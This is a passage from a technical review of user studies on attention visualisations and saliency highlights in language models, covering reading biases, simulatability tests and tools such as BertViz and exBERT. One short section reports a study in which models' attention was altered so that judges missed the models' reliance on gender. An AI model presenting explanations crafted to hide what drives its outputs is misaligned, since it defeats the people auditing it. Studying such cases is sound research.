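Bars removed the effect of word length almost completely (p = 0.38, compared with p < 0.0001 for ordinary shading). This was the study's clearest success, and it fits the idea that the size of the coloured box had caused the problem. But other irrelevant features still influenced readers, who continued to judge scores relative to one another even though Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to prevent this.

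Corrected shading did worse. It replaced the original effect of word length with a different one that Schuff and colleagues call equally distorting, and three features that had no significant effect with ordinary shading now had one. The researchers count the flat line for practice as a success for the correction, but practice had no significant effect with ordinary shading in this study either (p = 0.26), so there was no clear error to correct.

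The displays also changed the ratings overall. Compared with ordinary shading, bars lowered them by about a third to a half of a point on the 7-point scale, and corrected shading raised them by about 0.6 to 0.85 of a point. No one knows the correct rating for a given shade, so neither shift is an error in itself. The table's significance results are also only a rough guide, because with this many tests one or two features could be significant by chance. A feature can also narrowly miss significance with one display, as sentiment did with bars (p = 0.051), and reach it with another although its effect is about the same.

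### The influence of neighbouring words

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested whether the shade of one word changes how people interpret the word next to it. If "New" is dark and "York" is pale, a reader may read "New York" as one unit and rate "York" as more important than its shade justifies. The researchers used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told participants that the model was deciding whether each sentence was a fact. The analysis covered 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values from BART, a transformer.

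With random scores, a darker left neighbour made the rated word seem more important if the two words formed a common phrase, as in the "New York" example. Otherwise, a darker neighbour on either side made the rated word seem less important by comparison.

These effects were small compared with the effect of the word's own shade. The test statistic was 581 for shade, 16 for word length and between 0.5 and 1.5 for the three significant effects of neighbouring words. Two of those three only just reached significance (p = 0.038 and 0.049).

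With SHAP values, the only significant effect came from right neighbours within a phrase, the one combination that had shown no effect with random scores. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because a word's SHAP value is related to its neighbours' values. Their conclusion that neighbours can influence readers is sound, but the details are too unstable for a designer to predict which words people will overrate. They describe the study as only a "proof of existence". The effect of word length was much more robust, appearing in both of their groups and in all three of the earlier studies with ordinary shading.

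### Do these errors affect attention highlights?

None of these experiments on reading used attention weights, but the effect of word length probably carries over to them, because it appeared with random scores, integrated gradients and SHAP values. Those displays all put a coloured box behind each word, as attention highlights usually do, and readers can't tell from the shade alone which method produced it.

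Some ways of preparing attention scores could make the error worse. Adding up the weights of a split word's pieces already favours long words, and readers may then overrate those words further because their boxes are larger.

Other findings are less worrying for attention than for the scores in these experiments. After min-max scaling, shades have meaning only relative to one another, so people are right to judge a shade against the rest of the sentence, although Schuff and colleagues treat this as a distortion.

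Merging the words of a phrase may also do little harm, because the last layer's vector at "York" already includes information from "New".

The effect of a word's sentiment on readers could be a more serious problem. If people discount a highlighted full stop and overrate "terrible", they may think the model is more sensible than its weights indicate. Attention often gives large weights to punctuation, so readers would have many chances to make this mistake. But the evidence is mixed, because sentiment had a significant effect with random scores but not with ordinary shading of integrated gradients.

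The setting also differed from most uses of attention highlights, because participants were laypeople judging one word at a time in short sentences. A lawyer skimming a 100-page document may never compare the shades of two words closely enough for this bias to matter. It would be more likely to mislead a developer who wants to know which of two words got more attention.

### When the popular display is the misread one

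The five medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study gave bars the lowest ratings, but in Schuff and colleagues' study of laypeople, bars were the only display that removed the effect of word length. These results only partly support the conclusion that people prefer the display they misread, because the two studies used different kinds of bar. Carvallo and colleagues put horizontal bars under the words of a whole abstract, while Schuff and colleagues drew upright bars in a separate strip beside sentences of about a dozen words at most. Experts might have liked the upright bars more, and laypeople might have read the horizontal ones less accurately. Schuff and colleagues also did not test brightness, which the experts rated almost as highly as background colour.

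A single experiment could answer both questions. The same people would use all three displays to compare pairs of words with equal scores but different lengths, and their errors would show how well they read each display. They would then choose one to keep using, as a measure of preference.

Until then, background colour is a reasonable choice for finding passages in a long text, where a reader who overestimates a long word's score loses only a moment. Bars in a separate strip seem better for comparing the scores of particular words, provided the text is short.

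Designers can also add exact values to a colour display. The interface in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) shades each word of a language model's answer by the model's uncertainty about it, which the paper describes as common practice for such scores. Readers can point at a word to see its exact score and can hide the shading below a threshold they choose. The same controls would work for attention weights, but a reader who has misjudged a word by its shade may see no reason to check its exact value.

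## Do people draw correct conclusions about the model?

Users usually find attention weights sensible, but researchers have hardly tested whether the weights lead people to correct conclusions about a transformer. Readers in one guessing test did well with words chosen by attention, but the model was a recurrent network and only two people read each set of texts. A larger test, in which people edited reviews to change BERT's confidence, did not include attention.

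### Would people pick the same words?

Sen and others (2020) asked people to mark the words that mattered for classifying a text. Bibal and colleagues report agreement of about 70% on this task, so there was no single set of human markings to compare a model with. The attention weights of bidirectional recurrent networks matched the markings fairly well, especially for words whose importance the annotators agreed on.

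*Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) used eye tracking with 23 participants, who read film plots and answered questions about them. Recurrent and convolutional models performed better when their attention was more like the participants' reading. XLNet, the transformer that Carvallo and colleagues later showed to medical experts, performed best but did not follow this pattern. A transformer's attention can therefore differ from human reading without the model being worse at the task.

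Researchers can also train a model's attention to match words that people have marked. Bibal and colleagues consider this promising, partly because Strout and others found that users accepted the resulting explanations more readily. But if a model was trained to match the marked words, a close match is mainly evidence that the training worked.

### Rating real and shuffled weights

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) asked annotators whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to the model's prediction. The two tasks were classifying IMDb film reviews and answering questions, such as where a character is, about the very short stories in bAbI. For each task, the annotators rated 100 examples with the model's real weights and 100 with randomly shuffled weights, mixed together.

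| | Words judged relevant | Prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, real weights | 84% | 91% |
| IMDb, shuffled weights | 12% | 84% |
| bAbI, real weights | 98.5% | 98% |
| bAbI, shuffled weights | 22% | 24% |

Annotators approved of the real weights on both tasks. On bAbI, shuffling the weights ruined the model's answers, so the model clearly depended on them. On IMDb, shuffling lowered accuracy by only 7 points, even though the highlighted words now looked meaningless. The ratings of the real weights barely reflect this difference. It appeared only when the weights were shuffled, and that part of the experiment did not require human judges.

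Vashishth and colleagues conclude that when a model classifies a single text, attention does not provide a reason for the prediction. They argue that it works like a gate that lets through more or less of each word's state. One of their reviews reads "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The three words with the highest attention weights were "great", "too" and "bad". An annotator could reasonably call all three relevant and still not know whether the model classified the review as positive.

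The ratings also did little to reveal mistakes. With the real weights, the model misclassified 9% of the film reviews, and annotators judged the highlighted words relevant in half of them, compared with 87% of the correctly classified reviews. However, only about nine reviews were misclassified.

Vashishth and colleagues do not state how many annotators took part or which of their models produced the rated weights. Their argument about gates applies to their recurrent models. Agreement between annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for IMDb and 0.82 for bAbI, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But annotators can agree about which words look relevant and still be wrong about what the model used.

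### Choosing the better heat map

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, asked people to choose between the attention of an ordinary LSTM and that of their Diversity LSTM, which is trained to keep its states distinct.

The modification added a penalty to the training objective that grows with the average cosine similarity between each word's state and the mean of all the states, so training favours states that point in different directions. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, this similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.06, while accuracy barely changed (95.6% to 95.4%). Attention changed much more visibly. Punctuation, which made up 11% of the tokens, received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary model and 3.1% in the modified one.

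Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two heat maps on 200 examples from each of four datasets, with three people judging each example. They chose which heat map explained the prediction better overall, which was more complete (highlighted all the necessary words) and which was more correct (highlighted only important words). The table shows how often the majority chose the modified model's heat map.

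| Dataset | Overall | More complete | More correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 72.3% | 64.9% | 89.5% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 62.2% | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| Quora (do two questions mean the same?) | 88.4% | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| bAbI | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

The annotators had a clear preference, but they could skip examples they found hard to decide, so the percentages may overstate how often they saw a difference. Their reason is less clear. They were comparing heat maps for two different models, not choosing the more accurate account of one prediction, and may simply have disliked seeing commas highlighted.

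A heat map that highlights a full stop could be an accurate account of the ordinary model. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's states may summarise the whole context instead of representing individual words. If the state at the full stop summarises the review, a classifier could reasonably use it. Nearly every annotator would then reject a heat map that correctly showed where the model got its information.

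Mohankumar and colleagues tested faithfulness separately and found that it mostly improved too. In several datasets, removing the most attended states changed the modified model's decision sooner, and shuffling its attention weights changed the output more. The results were less consistent on SNLI, where people preferred the modified model's heat maps but the average correlation between attention and gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and with integrated gradients from 0.38 to 0.26. A different measure of agreement improved slightly on the same data, and gradients are not a ground truth, so this does not prove that the preferred maps were less faithful, but the annotators' choices could not show whether they were.

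### The right answer for the wrong reason

Annotators know the task but not how the model works, so their agreement with an attention visualisation shows only that it is plausible, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. This agreement can mislead when a model has learned a shortcut, because a correct prediction gives the reader no reason to suspect one.

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), three graduate students judged whether gender influenced recurrent models' predictions of people's occupations. They said it did for 66% of predictions when shown ordinary attention and for none when shown altered attention, although the models relied on gender in both cases. Three participants are too few to estimate how users in general would respond.

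### Guessing the prediction from five words

In a more demanding test, people try to work out what the model predicted. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) treats explanation as communication. A method picks a few words from a text, and a reader who sees only those words guesses the label. The success rate is the share of texts for which the reader's guess matches the classifier's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

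Two of the methods they tested used attention to choose words. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. The simplest method took the words with the highest attention weights. The second, which they call erasure, took the word with the most attention, blanked it out, ran the classifier again and repeated the process. A third method ranked words by the size of gradient × input. They did not test LIME or SHAP.

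Two people saw five words, in scrambled order, from each of 200 IMDb film reviews. Two others read 200 examples from SNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a first sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open a second one. They saw four scrambled words from the first sentence and the whole of the second.

| Words chosen by | IMDb, matched classifier | IMDb, matched true label | SNLI, matched classifier | SNLI, matched true label |
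|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 89.3% | 88.3% | 72.0% | 82.8% |
| Erasure | 89.3% | 86.3% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| Gradient × input | 73.5% | 73.0% | 65.8% | 76.8% |
| Explainer trained for this test | 96.8% | 89.3% | 58.0% | 70.0% |

Attention scored 16 points higher than gradients on film reviews and 6 points higher on SNLI. Serrano and Smith's removal tests gave the opposite order, with gradient rankings identifying the decisive items in fewer removals. Treviso and Martins suggest that the words whose small changes most affect the output are not always the most informative. If so, the two results are compatible, because attention may highlight words that are more informative to a reader, while gradients highlight words that have more influence on the model's output.

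Human readers were not tested with randomly chosen words, but a simple linear classifier was tested in their place. With ten words per film review, its guesses matched the main classifier's predictions 93.1% of the time when attention selected the words and 67.3% when they were random. On SNLI the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%, so the choice of words made little difference. It matched about 74% even with no words from the first sentence, because the second sentence often reveals the answer. The human readers' 72% on SNLI is therefore weak evidence that attention helped them.

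Readers could also tick a box when they were unsure. On film reviews, they ticked it for 23% of the examples with attention and 5% with erasure, although their guesses matched the classifier equally often. There were only two readers, so the gap may reflect one person's habits, but it is still a reason to record readers' confidence separately from whether their guesses are correct.

### Did readers guess the model or the truth?

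Treviso and Martins asked readers to predict the label of each document. On SNLI, when shown the words selected by attention, readers gave the true label 83% of the time but matched the classifier's prediction only 72% of the time. They were evidently solving the task themselves, and matched the classifier mostly when it was right.

The film reviews allow a rough estimate of how much attention revealed about the classifier's mistakes. There are only two labels, so a guess can match the classifier without matching the truth only when the classifier is wrong. The classifier misclassified about 8.2% of IMDb reviews, or roughly 16 in a sample of 200. If readers followed it on a share f of these mistakes, they would match the classifier more often than the truth by

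8.2 × (2f − 1) percentage points

With attention, this gap was 1 point, which means readers chose the classifier's wrong label for about 56% of its mistakes (f). Readers of the full reviews would probably have done so less often, so the words selected by attention did carry some information about the mistakes. But for nearly half of the mistakes, the words led readers to the true label, so someone using them to understand why the classifier failed would have seen no sign of failure. The estimate assumes that the sample had the usual error rate, and it rests on very few reviews.

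Treviso and Martins trained the explainer for this test together with a machine reader, so that the reader's guesses would match the classifier's predictions. Part of the time, they also gave the explainer the classifier's prediction. The explainer had a gap of 7.5 points, which makes f about 96%. It conveyed nearly every prediction, right or wrong, with an average of 2.7 words per review.

A method trained this way can succeed without explaining anything, because it can learn to pick "bad" out of a review whenever the prediction is negative, whatever caused the prediction. Treviso and Martins saw signs of this when they varied the explainer's access. With full access on IMDb, the machine reader matched the classifier 99.9% of the time, but the entropy of the chosen words, which measures how varied they are, fell to 3.7, compared with 9.4 for attention. They therefore limited access to 20%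 of the time, barred common function words and added a training term that tied the explainer to the classifier's internal states. Even so, the entropy on IMDb was only 6.1.

Given the trained explainer's words on SNLI, the machine reader matched the classifier 93.5% of the time, but people did so only 58% of the time, their worst result with any method. Training had apparently produced a code between the explainer and the machine reader that people couldn't interpret.

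Attention is not trained to communicate, so a private code is less of a worry. But as in other tests of simulatability, readers' success at predicting the classifier's output does not show that the classifier used the highlighted words.

### Editing reviews to lower BERT's confidence

In the editing test by Arora and colleagues, 173 crowdworkers, about 25 in each group, edited hotel reviews to try to lower a classifier's confidence in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. Their edits had to preserve what the review conveyed about the stay. For example, they could change "My husband and I" to "we", but they could not add a made-up complaint about a rude receptionist.

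Each participant worked on 20 reviews with highlights and 10 without, over about 90 minutes. They made 7.5 edits per review on average and saw the new prediction and confidence after each one. During the training reviews, the highlights changed as well. Each participant therefore saw the model's response to about 225 edited texts, which gave them a much better chance to learn about the model than Hase and Bansal's 16 fixed examples.

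None of the highlights showed attention weights. For BERT, the researchers tested LIME, integrated gradients and the word weights of a linear "student" model that they had trained to imitate BERT. The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of reviews. Another group saw the student's weights plus a list of the 20 words the student most associated with each class. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses about BERT's prediction and the average reduction in BERT's confidence, in percentage points.

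| What participants saw in training | Correct guesses | Reduction with highlights | Reduction without highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Student's word weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Participants always guessed before seeing any highlights for a review, so the first column measures what they had learned from earlier reviews. None of the explanations significantly improved these guesses.

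Integrated gradients helped people while they could see the highlights but made almost no difference afterwards, so participants learned little that they could apply to other reviews. The student's word weights seemed to have a more lasting effect, but on their own the estimated gain without highlights was uncertain, at 5.0 points (95% interval −0.7 to 10.7). Only the group that also had the word lists did clearly better once the highlights were gone, with a gain of 14.3 points.

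The lists describe BERT's general behaviour over thousands of reviews, whereas attention highlights, like LIME and integrated gradients, describe one text at a time. A lasting benefit from attention highlights therefore seems unlikely, although someone would have to test it. Averaging each word's attention over many reviews would produce a list, but it would not show which class each word counted towards.

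Participants who saw LIME highlights trusted them enough to act on them. In this group, 67% of first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, the highest share for any method, compared with about 20% expected if participants had ignored the colours. Yet they lowered BERT's confidence no more than people who had no explanation. Attention highlights could fail in the same way, and a questionnaire about helpfulness might not reveal it.

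Attention highlights might be more useful in the editing test than in the experiments where people judged hotel reviews themselves. In those experiments, the blue highlights helped little because they did not show which answer a word supported. In the editing test, participants can delete the word and see whether the model's confidence rises or falls. Adding one group of 25 people with attention highlights to the editing test would show whether this live feedback makes up for not knowing which answer a highlighted word supports.

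### Can people find a known fault?

The most useful test for an auditor would be to give people a model with a fault the researchers already know about and see whether attention helps them find it. A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that did this with a language model. In the nearest recent user study, Carvallo and colleagues asked medical experts how helpful attention was for explaining a model's classifications, but did not ask them to look for faults.

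Researchers themselves have found suspicious attention patterns. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a head in an image model that concentrated on text printed in the corner of chest X-rays. It did this in 123 of 200 X-rays. In one, the patch containing the text received a weight of 0.346, compared with 0.005 if attention were spread evenly. The head's map is almost black except for one bright spot, so a doctor might well notice the spot. But the doctor would first have to look at that head, and averaging the display over many heads would make it fainter.

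*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a visualisation cannot show whether an attention pattern causes the model's behaviour, so the doctor would then need to cover the text and run the model again.

A proper test of whether readers can find a fault also needs models without it. Pruthi and colleagues' students saw only models that relied on gender, so "yes" was never clearly the wrong answer. Suppose readers with attention highlights suspected gender bias in 66% of a biased model's predictions and in 60% of an unbiased model's. The 66% alone would look like a partial success, even though readers suspected the unbiased model almost as often. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues included normal models in their experiments with planted cues in images, and the same design would work for text. Some participants would see attention, others another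 attribution method or only the predictions, and all would say which models relied on the cue.

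## What have tests of BertViz, exBERT and similar tools found?

BertViz and exBERT let people inspect a transformer's attention heads one by one. Their original papers give worked examples but report no user tests. For similar tools, researchers have mostly collected comments from a few experts. The study that came closest to testing whether people draw correct conclusions had six participants and used a model that answers questions about images. Researchers have better evidence about some of the hypotheses they formed by looking at heads, because they could change the attention weights and measure the effect on the output.

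### From picture to hypothesis in BertViz

Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, demonstrated BertViz on BERT and on GPT-2, an OpenAI transformer that generates text. Besides the head view, the tool has a model view and a neuron view. In the model view, the user can scan thumbnails of all the heads for a shape and click on one to enlarge it. The neuron view shows how the weights are calculated. The user selects a word and sees its query, the keys of the other words and the products that add up to each score.

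BertViz's model view showed that many heads in GPT-2 put all their weight on the first token. Vig suggested that a head does this when the feature it detects is absent from the text. A token that receives so much attention despite carrying little relevant content is called an attention sink.

The neuron view also helped Vig interpret a different head, whose attention weakened steadily with distance. The queries of nearly all the words looked alike, so the head's attention seemed not to depend on what the words meant. A few of the 64 entries in each vector appeared to produce the weakening. Vig proposed altering those entries to control how far back the head attends, but did not try it.

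Vig's best-known example starts with GPT-2's completions of two prompts that differed only in their last word: "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same text ending in "He". GPT-2 continued the first with "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about'", as if the nurse were answering, and the second with "asked her if she ever had a heart attack", as if the doctor were speaking.

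Vig then used the head view to examine a head that seemed to link pronouns to the people they refer to. "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". The prompts were otherwise identical, so word order cannot explain the difference. This suggests the hypothesis that the head matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype and so contributes to the biased text.

The visualisation is consistent with the hypothesis but does not test it, because other heads might perform the same function or later layers might make little use of this head's output. Vig presented the head as a potential source of bias and left measuring the effect of attention on predictions to future work.

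### How exBERT adds a search for similar contexts

Because a pattern in one sentence may be a coincidence, *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020) combines a display of attention lines with a search through a large collection of sentences. Software first labels every word in the collection with its grammatical role, runs the model on each sentence and stores the vector for each token at every layer.

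In the main example, the user masks "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". A mask token replaces the word, and BERT has to predict what is missing. The tool searches a collection of text, here *The Wizard of Oz*, for the 50 tokens whose vectors are most similar to the mask's, and counts their grammatical roles in bar charts. In layer 1, the matches were mostly punctuation and words such as "the", and the mask attended mainly to itself. By layer 9, the matches indicated that BERT was predicting a verb.

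The user can also search by the output of chosen heads instead of the whole vector. For head 3 in layer 5, the matching tokens were verbs, and a second chart showed that those verbs usually attended most to an auxiliary such as "to". The user can then describe the head's behaviour in 50 contexts instead of one.

These 50 contexts are still a biased sample, since the tool picks them for their similarity to the first. Hoover and colleagues acknowledge that these contexts may not show what a head does in general. They recommend using exBERT to refine hypotheses that statistical tests can check later, and warn that "relying on attention alone as a faithful explanation, can lead to faulty interpretations".

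Another of their examples shows why. Given "The man visited the nurse and told", GPT-2 assigned a 90% probability to "her" as the next word and 6% to "him". When "doctor" replaced "nurse", "him" rose to 68% and "her" fell to 18%. The attention patterns in the last three layers looked essentially the same for both sentences, so someone comparing only those layers would have had no reason to suspect that the prediction had changed.

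### What experts said about similar tools

A brief search found no later controlled test of BertViz, and evaluations of related tools mostly concern usability. Wang, Turko and Chau (2021), in *DODRIO*, say that few people have evaluated how effective such tools are. Their tool colours each attention head by how well it matches the grammar or meaning of a text. They illustrated it with case studies and planned a user study.

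In *Attention Flows*, DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020) collected comments from three language researchers and seven crowdworkers who said they had studied computer science. Their tool draws each layer of BERT as a ring around the [CLS] token and traces attention inwards from ring to ring. It compares two versions of BERT, one with only general training and one trained further (fine-tuned) on a particular task. Participants used the tool freely and then described what they had found.

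The researchers liked the tool, though one considered its central display rather complex. The crowdworkers all reported that the fine-tuned model attended better to details that mattered for the task. However, the participants knew which model was which, so these reports may reflect what they expected of a fine-tuned model rather than what they saw in the display. Swapping the labels for half of the participants would have tested this. DeRose and colleagues also had no correct answers against which to score the comments.

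Li, Xiao and colleagues (2021) presented *T3-Vis* to a focus group of 20 language researchers, who saw the design and a demonstration and then had an open discussion, but did not use the tool themselves. Most of their praise was for how it displays attention in long documents, where lines between words become hard to follow. Some worried about a scatterplot that reduces the model's long vectors to two dimensions.

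Members of Li's research group also used T3-Vis in their own work. They examined attention heads to find out how a summarisation model generally behaved, but switched to gradients to find out why a topic classifier had labelled a text about business as sport. The gradients highlighted the job titles "hockey player", "football player" and "baseball player". This choice of methods fits the view that attention is better for describing a model's general behaviour than for explaining a single prediction.

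*AttentionViz* (2023) reports interviews with four experts, two of whom the designers had already consulted while planning the tool. The tool plots the queries and keys from many sentences as points, so that queries and keys with high attention between them tend to lie close together. The average rank correlation between query-key distance and dot product was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2. One expert still asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?", because fitting the vectors into two or three dimensions distorts distances. Another worried that showing all the heads at once might overwhelm people.

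In the interviews, two of the four experts noticed for themselves that many GPT-2 heads attend mostly to the first token. This was the only result that went beyond opinion, and the pattern is real, since Vig had reported it four years earlier. But it is among the most conspicuous patterns in the model, and people can spot it without judging what causes the output.

### Guessing a hidden answer from attention

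The evaluation in *VisQA* (2021) comes closest to measuring whether users draw correct conclusions. The tool displays the attention of a transformer that answers questions about images. Six deep-learning experts who had not worked on the tool each examined six questions, in sessions averaging about two hours. The researchers hid the model's answers and asked the experts to predict them, and to judge whether the model was reasoning or exploiting a bias, such as answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana.

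Participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly with about 75% accuracy, and its exact answer with 61% accuracy. The researchers report that participants identified whether the model exploited a bias with a precision of 75%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

These figures are encouraging, but the evaluation describes no group that worked without the attention display. The experts could see the image and the question, so they may have judged partly by how difficult the question looked. For the exact answers, an expert who always gave the true answer would have scored about 50%, only 11 points below the reported score, because the researchers balanced the questions between the model's successes and failures. There were at most 36 judgements of each kind, all about the same six questions.

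The result for bias has a further weakness. The researchers estimated whether the model had exploited a bias on each question from how rare the answer was in the data, and did not test this experimentally. An expert with a good sense of which answers are common could therefore have scored well without learning anything about the model.

VisQA also lets users test a suspicion directly, which produced more convincing evidence than the attention display did. The model correctly answered "mirror" when asked "Is this a mirror or a sofa", but answered "no" when asked "Is there a mirror in this image?" about the same image. In the dataset, "mirror" is the right answer to the first question 85% of the time, so the model had probably learned the usual answer. Users can also replace a head's attention with equal weights and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

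### Tools for learning how transformers work

Some interactive tools teach people how transformers work in general. Learning how softmax produces attention weights, for example, does little to help someone understand why a particular model classified a review as negative. Tests of these tools therefore cannot show whether attention weights explain a model's decisions.

In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser. Learners type their own text, follow it through the model and open each step, including the attention calculation, to see the mathematics. In a study with 90 participants, each using only one kind of material, the tool improved non-experts' understanding significantly more than a blog or a video did. The tool also covers the other parts of the model and the choice of the next word, so the improvement cannot be attributed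 to the attention display alone.

Cho and colleagues know of only two earlier interactive tools for learning about transformers. One, TransforLearn, shows how a translation model works. Eight beginners who used it scored significantly higher on six of eight questions than eight who read blog posts. On one of those six questions, participants had to pick out key words from an attention matrix, which the blog posts had not prepared their readers to do. A 2026 study of ViT-Explainer, a teaching tool for image transformers, had only six participants.

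### Checking the doctor-and-nurse hypothesis

A year after Vig noticed the head that linked "She" to "nurse", Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured how much such heads affect GPT-2's predictions. They used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotypical ending is "was caring", which makes the nurse "she", and the other ending is "was screaming", which makes it the farmer. They divided the probability of the second ending by that of the first and tested each head in three steps:

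1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the ratio.
2. Change "she" to "he" and record the ratio again. The proportional change is the total effect.
3. Restore "she", but give one head the attention weights it had with "he". The proportional change from the original ratio is that head's indirect effect.

Suppose the ratio is 0.40 with "she" and 0.50 with "he". The total effect is 0.50/0.40 − 1 = 0.25. If giving one head its "he" weights raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.42, that head's indirect effect is 0.05. The text in the third step is the same as in the first, so the change must come from that head's weights.

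In the small version of GPT-2, most of the 144 heads had little effect. Changing ten of them matched the effect of changing all 144, and the first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. A model with random parameters did not show this concentration.

Head 10 in layer 5, which Vig had found by eye, was among the three heads with the largest indirect effects. It attended directly to the stereotypical person. This is good evidence that a head view can lead an expert to an important head. But it is one success by the tool's designer, and we can't estimate from it how often such guesses fail.

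Someone looking for lines from "she" to "nurse" could easily have missed the other two heads in the top three. One attended to the words after the stereotypical person, not to "nurse" itself, and the other attended to the person who did not fit the stereotype.

The size of the effect depends on which sentences the researchers included. Their main analysis excluded those where swapping the pronoun had the opposite effect or only a slight one, leaving 87 of 160. The average total effect was 0.25 for those 87 and 0.115 for all 160. Tests on two other models that generate text supported the main findings, but results for BERT and related models were mixed.

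The same study suggests why attention looked unchanged in the exBERT example. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues changed individual entries in the vector for the occupation. Changes to the word's initial vector and in the first layer had the strongest effects. If "nurse" and "doctor" already differ there, an attention head can pass on different content with the same weights, so a display of the weights would not show the difference.

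### Building the patterns into new models

Another way to check a pattern is to build it into a model and see whether the model improves. The researchers who used T3-Vis on a summarisation model had noticed heads in which a word attended to its own repetitions. In one article, "photo" attended almost entirely to other occurrences of "photo". *Human Guided Exploitation of Interpretable Attention Patterns in Summarization and Topic Segmentation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) developed a procedure from this kind of observation.

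They ranked the heads of two BERT-based models by a gradient measure of importance and kept the top three in each layer. They then looked at the attention in five texts per task, which took less than an hour for each task. Three patterns stood out: words attended to their own repetitions, to words in the same sentence (or stretch of text), or to the word just before or after them.

To make sure that a pattern was not peculiar to those five texts, Li and colleagues calculated the average share of each head's attention that fitted it across a whole validation set. This share is hard to interpret alone, because even a head that spread its attention evenly over an article of ten equally long sentences would put 0.1 of it within the same sentence. They therefore kept a pattern only if at least one head scored more than three standard deviations above the average for all heads.

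They then trained small transformers in which some heads had to follow the patterns. The table shows the effect on ROUGE-1, a score out of 100 for the word overlap between a summary and a reference summary. The ordinary model scored 40.50.

| Patterns built in | Change in ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Repeated words | +0.03 |
| Same sentence | +0.05 |
| Neighbouring words | −0.16 |
| Repeated words and same sentence | +0.84 |
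| All three | +0.92 |

The patterns came from CNN and Daily Mail news articles, but they also improved summaries of articles in a separate dataset. On the task of dividing texts by topic, the F1 score rose from 0.671 to 0.727. When the team added new heads to the BERT summariser itself, ROUGE-1 rose from 42.34 to 42.58 if the heads followed the patterns.

So people looking at attention found something useful about the task. The gains do not prove that the original model relied on the same patterns, because a model may benefit from a rule it had never used. Li and colleagues did not compare their patterns with arbitrary ones that restrict attention equally. However, restriction alone probably does not explain the gains, because forcing heads to follow only the neighbouring-word pattern made the summaries slightly worse.

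The human part of the procedure remains untested. The team found the patterns themselves and left measuring how many patterns people would find for a given amount of effort to future user studies.

### What a proper test of a head view would measure

A test could use a behaviour whose causes researchers have already measured, such as GPT-2's response to swapped pronouns. The participants should be people who build or debug language models, because they use head views. Each would study several sentences and the model's outputs, then name three heads whose weights they think produce the effect. The researchers would score these choices against the measured indirect effects. Picking three of the 144 heads at random would give about a 20% chance of including at least one of the ten most influential.

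One group would use the head view, a second would get only a computed ranking of the heads, like the one Li and colleagues started from, and a third would get both. If the third group did no better than the second, the pictures would add nothing to the ranking. All participants would also predict how the model would handle new sentences after the researchers changed the heads the participants had named. This would show whether they had learned more than a list of numbers.

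The researchers should record confidence and perceived helpfulness separately from accuracy. They should also look for decoys, heads with a thick line from "she" to "nurse" but almost no effect on the output. A computer can search for these in advance. If participants chose decoys as often as influential heads with equally thick lines, they would be judging the heads by how plausible the lines looked.

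## Do the findings carry over to large models that generate text?

The reasons for doubting that attention weights explain a prediction carry over to large generative models, but it is much less clear whether attention displays help people use such models. Two studies of displays for code-writing models collected programmers' opinions but did not measure their performance. A display for a generative model also has to summarise far more weights, and much of the attention often goes to a first token that means little. Displays usually average the heads, which loses information that better ways of combining them can recover.

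### New weights for every generated token

A BERT classifier makes one prediction per text, so a designer can start from the [CLS] token's row of weights. Generative models predict one token at a time and have no [CLS] token. To choose the next token, the model uses the last layer's vector at the latest position. Every head computes a new row of weights for that position, covering the prompt and the text generated so far. A causal mask sets the weights on later positions to zero, so no token can draw on the text after it.

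Newer models also have more heads. BERT-base has 144, while CodeGen-2.7B, an open model for writing code, has 1,024, in 32 layers of 32 (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*). If CodeGen reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens and writes 200 more, its heads compute 204,800 rows of attention weights for the new tokens, or about 225 million weights. A BERT classifier has only 144 [CLS] rows, one per head.

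Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, accepts up to a million tokens, so a single row can have a million weights. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that only 24 of its 93 layers use softmax attention. The other 69 store a running summary of the text in a fixed amount of memory and do not compute weights that sum to 1, so an ordinary attention display would have to leave them out.

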